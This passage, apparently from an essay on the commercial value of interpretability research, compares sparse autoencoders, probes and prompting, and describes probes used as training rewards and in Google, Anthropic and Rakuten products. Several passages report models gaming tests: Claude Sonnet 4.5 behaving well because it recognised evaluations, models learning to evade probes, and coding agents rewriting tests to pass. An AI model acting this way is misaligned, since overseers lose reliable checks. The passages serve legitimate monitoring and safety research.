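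It is hard to say whether the finding came before the design. In 2023, another group had studied extreme activations in smaller transformers and introduced gates to help attention heads do nothing, mainly so that the models could run on less precise arithmetic. But gates have been common in neural networks since the 1990s, and another team had already improved performance by putting one on the output of attention. The Qwen paper tests its variants first and then explains why the best one works. Studying internals contributed, but a systematic search that ignored the attention sink would probably have found the same gate.

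Several large models use gated attention, which is evidence that its gain did not vanish with scale. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes its use in a 400-billion-weight American model. Kimi K3 also uses it, and Moonshot kept the gates when it redesigned those attention layers for K3.1 Pro in November 2026. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists gated attention in Marin, a 535-billion-weight model released the same month. The effect may be harder to see in small models. Rizwan and colleagues trained models of about a million weights and could not reproduce the gate's effect on the sink. A company that screened ideas only at that size could have missed gated attention.

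### A gate designed to replace outliers

The Qwen team's next study, *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), is the clearest case of an explanation of a large language model's internals leading to a design change. Transformers keep a running total, called the residual stream, to which each layer adds its output. In many models, a few numbers in this stream are enormous for almost every token. The team investigated what these outliers do.

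Their answer depends on normalisation, a step that divides the whole vector by its typical size before the next layer uses it. One huge number makes the divisor large, which shrinks all the others. The model can therefore use an outlier to control the scale of the other numbers. If so, the outlier itself should hardly matter to the next layer, and in the models they examined the learned weights on outlier positions were tiny, for example 0.006 where the average was 1. Removing the outliers should also do harm. When the researchers capped activations at 100, training broke down, and a cap of 1,000 slightly increased the final error.

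The explanation also implied that a model with a direct way to rescale its activations would not need outliers. The researchers added a small gate, called GatedNorm, after normalisation. In a model with 2 billion weights that already had gated attention, the largest activations fell from about 2,800 to 430 and the loss fell from 1.957 to 1.951. They report that methods of this kind raise benchmark scores by an average of 2 points and reduce the drop in performance when the model runs on 4-bit arithmetic, which costs less to run.

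Qiu and colleagues also argue that SwiGLU, whose inventor credited its success to divine benevolence, helps partly because it produces large activations that the model can use for rescaling. After they added their gates, a simpler relative of SwiGLU did slightly better, with a loss of 1.948.

GatedNorm was soon used in a larger model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The Qwen team widened the residual stream into four parallel branches and used the gate to control what each layer reads from them. The average score on nine benchmarks rose from 50.9% with an ordinary residual stream to 54.7%, but an earlier widened design without GatedNorm had already reached 54.5%. The gate mattered more for stability, which has commercial value because a training run that breaks down wastes computation. When the team set the learning rate at four times its best value, the earlier design's training error spiked frequently,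 while the new design stayed stable. In a separate comparison, the team found that the gate was a key reason for this stability.

This case is strong on the order of events, on method and, so far, on scale, but trial and error led to the same design. The Qwen team also tested many ways of reading the widened stream, and *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* notes that the best one had exactly the form of GatedNorm. Knowing about GatedNorm may have helped the team choose what to test, but the agreement suggests that interpretability brought the improvement forward by perhaps months rather than years. A few months can still be valuable to a company whose rivals are only a few months behind, though Qwen published the design for anyone to copy.

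### The dispute over diffuse influence

All of these cases can be traced through papers and citations. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued in the 2024 exchange that interpretability's main effect on capabilities may not be traceable this way. He compared Chris Olah's work to a good linear algebra textbook and thought it had probably improved many decisions about capabilities.

Gao asked for an example of interpretability work that had strongly affected people's intuitions about capabilities. One possible answer is a 2016 article by Olah and two colleagues on the faint checkerboard patterns that image generators often produced. The patterns came from uneven overlap in the step that enlarges the image, and a simple change of method removed them. In an earlier forum discussion, a supporter of interpretability called this the best candidate so far for a capabilities success, but added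 that it had done less to improve benchmarks than to make models do what people intended. The supporter also described automated architecture search as a "formidable" competitor to design based on understanding.

Interpretability research can also influence models through the people it trains. One participant in the 2024 exchange argued that it teaches young researchers skills useful in ordinary, well-paid engineering jobs at AI companies. Greenblatt doubted that companies fund the work for that reason. If the research does teach these skills, a company could profit from an interpretability team without using any of its findings, although it might get the same benefit by training people on something else.

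The companies' own dated proposals and experiment logs would be the most informative evidence, because they would show how many attempted changes began with a finding about internals and whether those succeeded more often than the rest. Zhao and colleagues found that only two of 19 published modifications clearly beat a strong baseline at their smaller scale. If five of every 19 ideas inspired by interpretability clearly beat it on the same test, Habryka's case would look much stronger.

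An experiment could also measure how much interpretability findings help. Researchers or AI agents could compete to improve a model, as in Jaffe and Sherburn's study, with half of them receiving interpretability findings about it and the other half ordinary test results. The measure would be how much computation each group needed. The experiment would reveal little about Olah's past influence, because both groups would have learned from a field he had already helped to shape.

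Outsiders can't trace most model improvements to their sources, because the records are trade secrets. A company that had found a valuable use for interpretability would have good reason to hide it, so the lack of public examples is weaker evidence for Gao's view than it seems. Gao, an OpenAI researcher, has seen more than most people, but only inside one company, and told Habryka that confidentiality ruled out going into detail. The published record comes largely from companies that release their models, such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Even their reports mostly describe ideas that worked, and a citation shows that the team knew of a finding, but not that the finding changed the design.

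## Experiments comparing interpretability methods with simpler ones

Controlled experiments avoid the problem of deciding who deserves credit for a design. Researchers give an interpretability method and a simpler one the same task and compare the results. The simpler method, or baseline, matters commercially because a company gains nothing from a tool that works if something cheaper works just as well. Suppose an interpretability method would earn *V* and cost *K*, while the best baseline would earn *V*₀ and cost *K*₀. The payoff from choosing interpretability is then

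(*V* − *K*) − (*V*₀ − *K*₀)

For example, a bank might use a sparse autoencoder to stop its chatbot from discussing rival banks. But adding a sentence to the chatbot's instructions would cost almost nothing, so the autoencoder pays off only if it works enough better to justify the extra cost.

At first, researchers judged sparse autoencoders mostly by how accurately they reproduced a model's activations, a measure with no clear link to practical use. In early 2025, three groups tested the autoencoders against baselines on practical tasks, and the autoencoders did poorly.

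### Steering and concept detection

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared more than a dozen methods on two of Google's open models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with roughly 2 billion and 9 billion weights. The team included Potts, who rejects the bitter-lesson objection to interpretability, so the comparison did not come from opponents of the field. For each test, the team drew 500 concepts from a public list of labelled sparse-autoencoder features. Another language model wrote passages with and without each concept.

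In the steering test, the model had to follow an ordinary instruction while working in a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A language model judged how well the response included the concept (*c*), followed the instruction (*i*) and read as fluent English (*f*), each on a scale from 0 to 2. The overall score was

3 / (1/*c* + 1/*i* + 1/*f*)

so a zero on any one of the three made the total zero. In the detection test, each method had to recognise which passages contained the concept. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a random passage with the concept than to a random passage without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

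| Method | Detection | Steering, 2B model | Steering, 9B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoRA (a cheap form of fine-tuning) | not tested | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Difference in means is about the simplest way to find a direction for a concept. Researchers average the activations on passages with the concept, then subtract the average for passages without it. ReFT-r1, a method the team introduced, learns a single direction for both detecting the concept and steering the model.

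The detection results count against sparse autoencoders but not against interpretability as a whole, because the three best methods all use activations and all did slightly better than prompting. Part of the autoencoders' low score was due to the labels on their features. When Wu and colleagues instead used labelled examples to choose the best feature for each concept, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. They acknowledge that the public labels, which an automated system wrote, tend to describe individual words and miss abstract ideas. The task was also fairly easy, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.

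The steering results are worse for the whole field. Prompting did about 50% better on the larger model than on the smaller one, while none of the activation-based methods in the table improved much. Sutton's followers would expect this, because a bigger model follows instructions better, so prompting improves without extra work from the person writing the prompt. Two models from one family are weak evidence of a trend, but an interpretability company should worry about competing with a baseline that its customers' model suppliers are improving anyway.

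### Sparse autoencoders against ordinary probes

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a test of detecting harmful requests to a chatbot, a task with an obvious commercial use. They trained detectors on the activations that harmful and harmless requests produced in Gemma 2 9B. Some of the harmful requests included jailbreaks, texts meant to trick a model into complying. Some of the harmless ones quoted harmful text but asked only for a word count. The hardest test used 3,850 requests from other datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

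On the unfamiliar requests, an ordinary linear probe reached an AUROC of about 0.999 and did better than detectors built from sparse autoencoder features. The team had expected the autoencoders to do well here, because a detector built from a few readable features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data than a probe that can use everything in the activations. The best single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training data. Detectors with about 20 features could, but they did worse than the probe on new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

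Another experiment suggests one reason. The researchers trained a probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations instead of the activations themselves. Its AUROC was only 0.002 lower than the ordinary probe's on familiar kinds of request, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. The autoencoder had apparently discarded information that the probe needed for unfamiliar requests.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a much broader test, covering 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. The researchers simulated an engineer who tries five standard kinds of classifier and keeps whichever does best on a validation set. They then added sparse-autoencoder probes to the engineer's options and measured whether the chosen classifier did better on new data. With plenty of training data, the engineer chose a sparse-autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113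 tasks, and average performance fell slightly.

Kantamneni and colleagues also made the tasks harder in ways that might favour readable features. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, or mislabelled up to half of the examples. None of these changes gave the autoencoders an advantage on average. The autoencoders often performed worse than ordinary probes when the test data differed in kind from the training data. For example, one feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English (0.99) but poorly in French (0.64), because it barely responded to translations.

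The choice of baseline strongly affected the results. In 2024, Anthropic researchers reported that autoencoders using information from every token in a text slightly beat ordinary probes at detecting misuse of biology. When Kantamneni and colleagues copied this approach on 60 tasks and compared it with probes that used only the last token, the autoencoders won 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2%. They then let the ordinary probes learn which tokens to use, and the autoencoders' share of wins fell to 8.7%. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, a post about the project, reports that promising results repeatedly disappeared once the researchers tried hard to find a strong baseline.

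Both groups found one good use for autoencoders, which was exposing faults in their datasets. Smith and colleagues noticed that a feature for question marks separated their harmful and harmless requests very well, and realised that only the harmless set contained questions. Kantamneni and colleagues found that the AI-written passages in one dataset tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. They later showed that an ordinary classifier could reveal the same fault, but they had first noticed it through the autoencoder. A company may pay for a tool that finds a problem nobody suspected, even if a simpler tool could have found it too.

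These results show that using only a few human-readable features can reduce accuracy. A company that only needs to detect problems has little reason to accept that loss. The results don't show that learning beats hand-built knowledge, because sparse autoencoders also learn their features from data.

### Google DeepMind's change of direction

Smith and colleagues announced that they would give less priority to improving sparse autoencoders, while keeping them as one tool among others. They suspected that the field had invested too much in autoencoders. They wrote that their own results alone would not have justified the change, but that several groups had found the same thing on different tasks.

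Google DeepMind's team went further in December 2025 with *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which describes a move away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team says researchers should choose a measurable task that stands in for a real goal and start with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing, steering or reading the model's written reasoning, turning to complex methods only when those fail. It still allows open-ended exploration but aims to limit it to about two weeks before looking for a task that can validate the findings. The team regrets spending much of 2024 improving how well autoencoders reconstruct activations, because it learned little from better reconstruction scores about what the autoencoders could do.

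The main example is Anthropic's usual safety testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the activations that corresponded to this awareness and subtracted it while the model ran, the measured rate rose to about 8%. The usual alternatives to interpretability were weak here, because it is difficult to write tests realistic enough to fool a capable model. But the researchers found the best direction by comparing the activations on a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not improve on it.

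Google DeepMind concluded that autoencoders are powerful for discovering things nobody was looking for, but that a researcher who already knows what to study will do better by building a dataset. The new policy is meant to make advanced AI safe, so it isn't a judgement about profit. But a business would reach much the same rule by asking how much each method improves on the cheapest one that works.

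Some researchers think the rule is short-sighted. One reply to *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories, and that demanding practical benefits within ten years discourages major discoveries. Another replied that most progress comes from modest improvements. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum essay from 2026, objects that interpretability has overheads that other methods avoid, so judging both by task performance favors whatever beats the baseline and may neglect understanding. This is a reasonable complaint about how to run a science, but the overheads still cost a company money. If the critics are right, companies may have the least reason to fund the most important interpretability research.

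### Retests in 2026

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) partly defends sparse autoencoders against AxBench's results. Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that bad labels had caused much of the poor steering, so they relabelled the features using posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag questions with topics such as "baseball". They matched each tag to a feature that was active on most posts with that tag and few without it, then steered Gemma-2-9B with the best matches. On several forums, the autoencoders scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, more than three times AxBench's score for autoencoders. Prompting also did better with the new labels and still outscored the autoencoders.

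The improvement is large, but it would not help every customer. Jørgensen and Hansen tested features that matched their labels unusually well, whereas a business may want to control a concept that the autoencoder has no good feature for. They also needed labelled data, which removes the main attraction of an autoencoder. They describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model, which makes it less useful in production, and see more value in it for research.

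Better labels can't help if the features are wrong. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper, reports a test of four leading autoencoder designs on artificial data with known features. Three of the designs recovered only 7 to 9% of those features, even though the reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce activations fairly well while missing most of the concepts behind them. Results may differ on real models, but this test supports Google DeepMind's regret about pursuing better reconstruction scores.

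### Using a probe as the reward in training

Probes did well in most of these comparisons, and Goodfire has used them to train a model to make fewer false claims. Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, and long answers about history or law are harder to check than proofs or programs. A strong language model can look up each claim on the web, but doing this for every answer in a training run is expensive. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, replaced most of that checking with probes, in a first test of intentional design, Goodfire's plan to guide training with interpretability. They worked in five steps:

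1. Gemma-3-12B, an open Google model, wrote long answers to questions about subjects such as biology, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, picked out the factual claims and used web search to decide which were false.
2. The team used these labels to train two probes on Gemma's activations. One found the claims in a text, and the other estimated the probability that each claim was false.
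3. When the second probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to keep, retract or correct it, and write a suitable reply.
4. Gemini graded examples of these replies. The team trained two more probes to predict the grades, one for retractions and one for corrections.
5. Reinforcement learning then trained Gemma for 360 steps to write replies that these probes scored highly.

The full reward was

reward = probe score × legibility × relevance

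The original Gemma scored legibility and relevance from the text of the reply. The team multiplied the scores, so a reply that scored high on the probe but made no sense received a low overall score.

During training, a frozen copy of the original model processed each reply from the model in training, and the reward probes ran on the copy's activations. The model in training could therefore affect its reward only through the words it wrote. If the probes had run on its own activations, it could have earned a higher reward by changing how it represented a false claim while still writing the same words.

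The complete system reduced false claims by 58%. Of that reduction, 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims by itself, and 13 came from correcting or retracting the flagged claims. The other 35 came from inserting the corrections while Gemma was still writing, which seemed to make the rest of the answer more careful. To get this result, the system wrote 32 possible replies to each flagged claim and used the probes to choose one.

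Most of the benefit therefore depends on running the probes whenever someone uses the model. Without any reinforcement learning, Gemma with probes and inserted corrections made roughly 31% fewer false claims, so a company could get about half of the improvement that way. The system caught only 56% of the trained model's false claims. Of those, Gemma corrected 22%, properly retracted 36% and mishandled 42%. About 15% of the claims the system flagged were true.

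### Cost and general ability

Computing the rewards with probes for the first 300 steps cost about $3,818. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,064, or 90 times as much. The comparison does not show that the probes trained Gemma as well as Gemini would have. The team still needed Gemini's labels to train the probes.

Having Gemma grade its own replies is a tougher baseline that is also cheap. The researchers had the untrained Gemma write 256 replies to each false claim and grade them from 1 to 10. The replies the probes ranked highest were right more often than those Gemma graded highest, by nearly 15 percentage points. Gemma's activations evidently contained information about which replies were good that its grades did not reflect. This is better evidence for interpretability than the comparison with Gemini, because the probes beat a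 cheap alternative on quality. A buyer would also want to know how the probes compare with a small text classifier trained on the same labels.

The training had little effect on general ability. Scores on ten standard benchmarks changed by at most two percentage points. The biggest change was a fall from 69.2 to 67.2 on the knowledge test MMLU, which matters because the training was meant to make the model more accurate. The trained model's answers contained an average of 63.4 factual claims, compared with 63.6 before training, so the model had not simply learned to make fewer claims. Inserting corrections lowered the average to 59.1. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini rated the trained model's answer better 50.9% of the time.

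Gemini supplied the labels for the probes and also measured the final results, so a consistent mistake by Gemini could have affected both. The researchers checked samples by hand to reduce this risk. Answers also occasionally degenerated after many inserted corrections, a problem a company would have to fix before selling such a system.

### Whether training teaches a model to evade the probe

Researchers have long worried that training against a probe will make the probe useless. A network that loses reward whenever the probe detects a behavior can stop the behavior, or it can continue and represent the behavior in a way the probe no longer detects. Goodfire concedes that simple versions of the method do fail this way. It uses the frozen copy to address the problem, and says this kept working through billions of tokens of reinforcement learning.

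The frozen copy still leaves the model one way to cheat, which is to find wording that the probes score highly even though the claim is false. Gemini's separate fact-check found fewer false claims, which is evidence that this did not happen on a large scale. In a test on a single training run, the reward probes also worked about equally well on the trained model's own activations, where they should have done worse if the model had learned to hide false claims from them.

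Prasad and colleagues conclude that avoiding false claims was easier for this model to learn than fooling the probes. They add that more training could change this. A larger model might also be better at finding a way to fool them. Goodfire's leaders advised against using intentional design on frontier models for now, and called its techniques immature in their interview with Cognitive Revolution.

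A model that learns to evade a probe is more dangerous when the company has no other reliable way to detect the fault. The company can find false claims by checking facts on the web, but it may have no other reliable check for deception. Goodfire suggests using one set of interpretability techniques in training and keeping a different set for testing. That would preserve an independent check only if training does not also weaken the second set, and whether it does still has to be tested.

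### Predicting the side effects of training data

Goodfire has also found a use for sparse autoencoders in preference training, a late stage in which a model learns from pairs of responses, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. A dataset may contain hundreds of thousands of pairs, and the preferred responses may share habits that developers didn't intend to teach. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (June 2026) introduces a method for forecasting these side effects before training.

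The method measures how strongly each feature responds to the two responses in a pair. For feature *i* the difference is

Δ*ᵢ* = *fᵢ*(preferred) − *fᵢ*(rejected)

where *fᵢ* is the feature's strength in the model before preference training. The researchers average this difference over a group of similar prompts and divide by its standard deviation:

*d* = average Δ*ᵢ* / standard deviation of Δ*ᵢ*

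Goodfire treats a *d* of about 0.2 as a small effect and 0.8 as a large one. If preferred responses consistently activate a feature for flattery more than rejected ones do, training will probably make the model more flattering. The researchers also split the dataset in half and treat the result as probable noise if the halves give opposite signs. They can then find the response pairs responsible for a predicted change and alter the data or the training.

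Goodfire tried the method on Olmo 3, a language model from the non-profit laboratory Ai2. Ai2 publishes the preference data and intermediate versions of the model, so Goodfire could change one part of the training and measure the effect. According to Ai2 (2026), preference training had improved Olmo's general abilities but also made it more likely to comply with harmful requests, such as requests for dangerous instructions as part of a story. Goodfire traced part of the problem to pairs in which the preferred response complied with the request and the rejected one discouraged it. It then tested changes designed to reduce the harm while keeping the other gains.

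Developers already knew to test for harmful compliance, but Goodfire's method also found an effect that no one would have thought to test for. One group of prompts asked for fan fiction in which characters relaxing in a pond pass gas and kill the nearby fish, and preference training made Olmo more likely to write such stories. This finding has no obvious commercial value, but the same method could reveal unexpected behavior that matters to customers.

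An earlier Goodfire method, described in *Probe based data attribution*, compared a model before and after preference training, so the company had to pay for the training first. The newer method forecasts the effects of training, which is worth more because a forecast can prevent a failed run. *Where do LLM values come from*, a post by other researchers, describes the newer method's predictions as correlating with actual changes in behaviour. That is encouraging, but to judge its commercial value, the method should be compared with a cheaper way to inspect the data, such as having a language model read it.

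Another post, *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, describes an experiment that includes this baseline. The researchers took a small sample of data from a different stage of Olmo's training and scored each example with a probe, with a language model that read it, or with variants of Goodfire's activation-based approach. They then removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained the model and compared the results with those from removing examples at random. Many broad behaviours came back even when the researchers trained on a narrow slice of the data, perhaps because almost any of it pushes the model towards acting as an assistant. The main exception was refusing harmful requests, which was much easier to change by filtering. Finding the relevant examples may therefore do less to fix other behaviours than it did for harmful compliance, where Goodfire succeeded.

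### The tasks where interpretability has an advantage

When a company knows what behaviour it wants and can describe it in words, other methods rarely do better than prompting. When it wants to detect a known problem and has labelled examples, a probe is accurate and takes little compute, and a sparse autoencoder usually adds nothing. Autoencoders look more useful when nobody knows what to look for, as with Olmo's odd stories or the faults in the two groups' datasets, but simpler methods can work there too. Researchers at Anthropic once trained a model to have a hidden goal and challenged other teams to discover it. Autoencoders helped, but an ordinary semantic search of the training data, which finds passages by meaning, was also a good baseline.

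There is only weak evidence for the expected advantage of interpretability methods when labelled examples are scarce. Kantamneni and colleagues found that autoencoders gave no benefit on average, even with very few examples. They do cite an earlier study in which autoencoders were better than baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (search patterns used in programming) when labelled data was scarce. Smith and colleagues consider such successes rather niche.

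Labels are also becoming less scarce, because language models can write them. Each example in AxBench cost less than $0.00006, so the 144 training examples for a concept cost less than one cent. Scale is therefore removing a reason to use interpretability, except for behaviours for which convincing examples are hard to make, such as a model's awareness that someone is testing it. Barez and colleagues think it remains unclear whether mechanistic methods are good enough for the important failures that external testing misses.

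The probe's more dependable advantage is its lower cost, since a language-model judge, unlike a probe, has to read the text again and perhaps search the web. Prasad and colleagues suggest combining the two by calling the judge only when the probe is uncertain. If the judge costs 90 times as much as the probe and checks 10% of cases, the average cost is 1 + 0.1 × 90 = 10 times that of the probe alone, or one-ninth that of using the judge every time.

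The money saved depends on how much checking a company does. In Goodfire's experiment, the estimated saving was about $340,000. If computation became ten times cheaper for both methods, the saving on the same training run would be about $34,000. But companies have tended to use more computation as it gets cheaper, and a company that ran ten times as much training would still save about $340,000.

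## Interpretability tools in deployed products, and what customers and investors have paid

Probes take so little compute that companies already use them in products. Google and Anthropic run them alongside their chatbots to detect misuse, and the Japanese internet company Rakuten uses them to find personal data in messages. Investors have also put more than $200 million into Goodfire, an interpretability company, though they are betting on future earnings.

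### Google's probes for Gemini

Google wants to stop people from using its Gemini models to attack computer systems. Training the models to refuse such requests isn't reliable enough, so Google also monitors the requests. Monitoring them with a second, equally capable language model might double the cost of the service. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper monitor, a probe that Google DeepMind trained on activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

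Long requests were the main difficulty. A simple probe scores every token and averages the scores. Suppose a request contains 900,000 tokens of ordinary code that score 0 and 50 tokens of attack that score 10. The average is about 0.0006, almost the same as for a harmless request. In Google's tests, the averaging probe missed 99% of the attacks in long requests.

The team's solution was to average over windows of ten tokens and keep the highest result:

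score = max over *t* of (Σ *αⱼvⱼ* / Σ *αⱼ*)

Both sums cover the ten tokens ending at position *t*, where *vⱼ* is the score of token *j* and *αⱼ* is the importance the probe has learned to give it. In the example, a window inside the attack still scores 10, no matter how much code surrounds it. Using only the highest-scoring tokens would be even more sensitive, but one version that did this falsely flagged 44% of long, harmless requests.

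The team compared its probes with Gemini models that it had instructed to judge the same requests.

| Test | Averaging probe | Window probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary requests | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Missed attacks, short requests | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks, long requests | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
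| Missed attacks, spread over a conversation | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed attacks, rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Overall weighted error | 6.18% | 2.64% | 2.04% |

In these results, Flash did slightly better overall than the window probe, although Kramár and colleagues at one point describe their probes as better than language models. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro also did slightly better, with an error of 2.21%, and the smaller Flash Lite did worse, with 3.71%. The probe cost less than one ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models.

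The overall error weights a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are very rare. Suppose a service receives 10 million ordinary requests and 1,000 short attacks. The window probe would catch about 914 of the attacks and wrongly flag 70,000 ordinary requests, so about 1.3% of its alarms would be real. Flash would catch the same number of attacks with 30,000 false alarms, so about 3% of its alarms would be real.

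Google's researchers therefore combined the probe with Flash, as Prasad and colleagues suggest, using Flash only when the probe's result was uncertain. This combination can make fewer errors than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The best results came from sending about 8% of requests to Flash, although the margins of error are wide. If monitoring every request with Flash would cost $20 million a year, a system at one-fiftieth of the cost would save $19.6 million.

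Google used these findings when it deployed probes in the public versions of Gemini. This is stronger evidence of commercial value than a laboratory result, because Google could have chosen any of the alternatives. The probes are still a limited defence, and Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them.

### Anthropic's misuse classifiers

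Booth reports that Anthropic also uses probes as guardrails, which can flag problems before an answer reaches the user. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared probes with separate classifiers for detecting jailbreaks. A linear probe did about as well as a classifier 2% of the chatbot's size while adding almost no computation.

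The cost of running a language model is roughly proportional to its size, so replacing such a classifier with a probe saves about 2% of the cost of running the chatbot. For a company that spends $1 billion a year on answering requests, that is about $20 million a year. Comparing the probe with a full-sized judge would greatly overstate the saving.

Cunningham and colleagues retrained only the model's final layer as a detector, and it outperformed separate classifiers a quarter of the model's size, which would add about 25% to the running cost. Like a probe, the detector reuses what the model has already computed, but nobody has to interpret those computations.

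Anthropic has since developed a newer system, Constitutional Classifiers++. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a monthly review of research, discusses it alongside Google's probes and concludes that combining probes with classifiers can greatly reduce cost and also reduce errors. Since the two competitors independently adopted similar designs, the benefit is probably not limited to one company's models. For the same reason, probes don't give either company much of an edge over the other.

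### Personal data at Rakuten

Rakuten wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agents before processing them further. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes the system the two companies built in 2025. To protect privacy, they trained it on invented messages, but it had to work on real ones in English and Japanese.

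The system passes each message through Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that runs beside the main one. A sparse autoencoder turns the activations from one layer into features, and a probe uses the features to decide whether each token is personal data. Goodfire measured the results with the F1 score:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Here *P* is the share of flagged items that are personal data, and *R* is the share of personal data that the system finds. The probe scored 96%. When Goodfire instead prompted the same Llama model to find the personal data, the model scored 51%. Larger models did about as well as the probe, but GPT-5 Mini cost about 10 times as much and Claude Opus 4.1 about 500 times as much.

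The jump from 51% to 96% overstates the value of looking inside the model, because the probe was trained on labelled examples and the Llama model had only instructions. For a fairer baseline, Goodfire also fine-tuned DeBERTa, a considerably smaller language model, on the task. DeBERTa found as many items as the probe when only exact matches counted, and more when partial matches counted too.

Goodfire admits that fine-tuning is the better choice for some customers. But it argues that a company already running the Llama model can add probes for other things at almost no cost, without affecting the existing ones. If running Llama costs twenty times as much as running one small fine-tuned model, and each new task needs another small model, probes become cheaper once the company has more than twenty tasks. A company with only one task would pay more for probes and have no use for the ability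 to add others.

Rakuten is also an exception to the poor record of sparse autoencoders. On its real messages, probes on autoencoder features outperformed probes on raw activations, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had found no such advantage on average. Goodfire suggests that the gap between invented and real messages may have been unusually large, and that a smaller dictionary of features may have helped. Much of the text was also in Japanese, which Llama handles less well, and the autoencoder had no advantage in a separate test on English alone. Rakuten deployed the autoencoder version, which Goodfire calls the first known use of the technique in a company's guardrails.

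### A monitor for models on Baseten

A company can attach a probe only to a model whose activations it can read. Customers who use Claude or GPT over the internet receive only text, so they depend on Anthropic or OpenAI for any probing. Customers who run an open-weight model can read its activations themselves, and many of them rent computing power from specialists such as Baseten. In October 2026, Goodfire released a monitor for models that Baseten hosts.

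The monitor reportedly builds on research into reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score by cheating instead of doing the task as intended. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that when models cheat, their activations contain a clear signal that probes can detect while the model is working. Such a monitor could help a customer whose coding agent might rewrite a test to make a faulty program pass.

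The potential market is large. Silicon Valley Daily's *Baseten Reels In $1.5 Billion Series F* (2026) reports that Baseten handles more than a billion model calls a day, and that leading application companies spend 30 to 50% of their model budgets on custom models and on open models they have trained further. The figures come from a Baseten announcement, and Baseten has an interest in the trend. If they are roughly right, though, many customers have models they could monitor this way.

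At that volume, handling false alarms could cost more than running the probes. If a monitor checked a billion calls a day and wrongly flagged 0.1%, it would raise a million false alarms daily. Checking them with a language model at one cent each would cost $10,000 a day, and checking them by hand would be impractical. A customer comparing monitors therefore needs to know the cost of handling alarms as well as running the monitor.

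### Whether deployed probes fit the bitter lesson

A sceptic can fairly claim these products as support for Sutton's argument. Their probes learn from labelled examples, and nobody had to work out which circuits detect an attack or an address. The engineers needed to know that probes work well on a middle layer, but they could have found this out by trying several layers.

Google's experiments also compared human design with computation. AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program and keep the versions that score best, started from an existing type of probe and searched for better ones. Its best design had an error of 2.53%, statistically indistinguishable from the window probe's 2.64%. Kramár and colleagues also trained an older type of probe directly on long requests. This reduced its error to 2.38%, slightly better than the window probe, but made training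 22 times as expensive. The results resemble Sutton's pattern because the window probe's clever rule saves money while computation is scarce but may become unnecessary as computation gets cheaper.

The probe's design still mattered at the time. Moving from the averaging probe to the best design reduced the typical error from 6.4% to 2.5%. That reduction was more than 13 times the typical gain from training a probe 100 times and keeping the best version. But it came from knowing how to combine scores over a long text, which doesn't require knowing what any neuron does.

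The products are evidence against the broader claim that scale will make access to a model's internals worthless. A probe reuses computation that the monitored model has already done, so its cost barely rises if that model becomes ten times larger. A language-model judge that has to keep up with the model may become much more expensive. Scale therefore tends to preserve the probe's cost advantage, even if language models remain better at catching unfamiliar attacks.

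The staffing of the Gemini probes also complicates the case against interpretability teams. Kramár, Arthur Conmy, Rohin Shah and Neel Nanda worked on both the probes and the earlier Google DeepMind study in which sparse autoencoders did poorly. Joshua Engels had co-written the broader study with Kantamneni. Their earlier research did not produce a product, but the company had people who knew how to test probes properly when it needed them. A company could have hired engineers to build probes without funding the earlier work, but they might have taken longer to learn which methods to avoid.

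### From Ember to Silico

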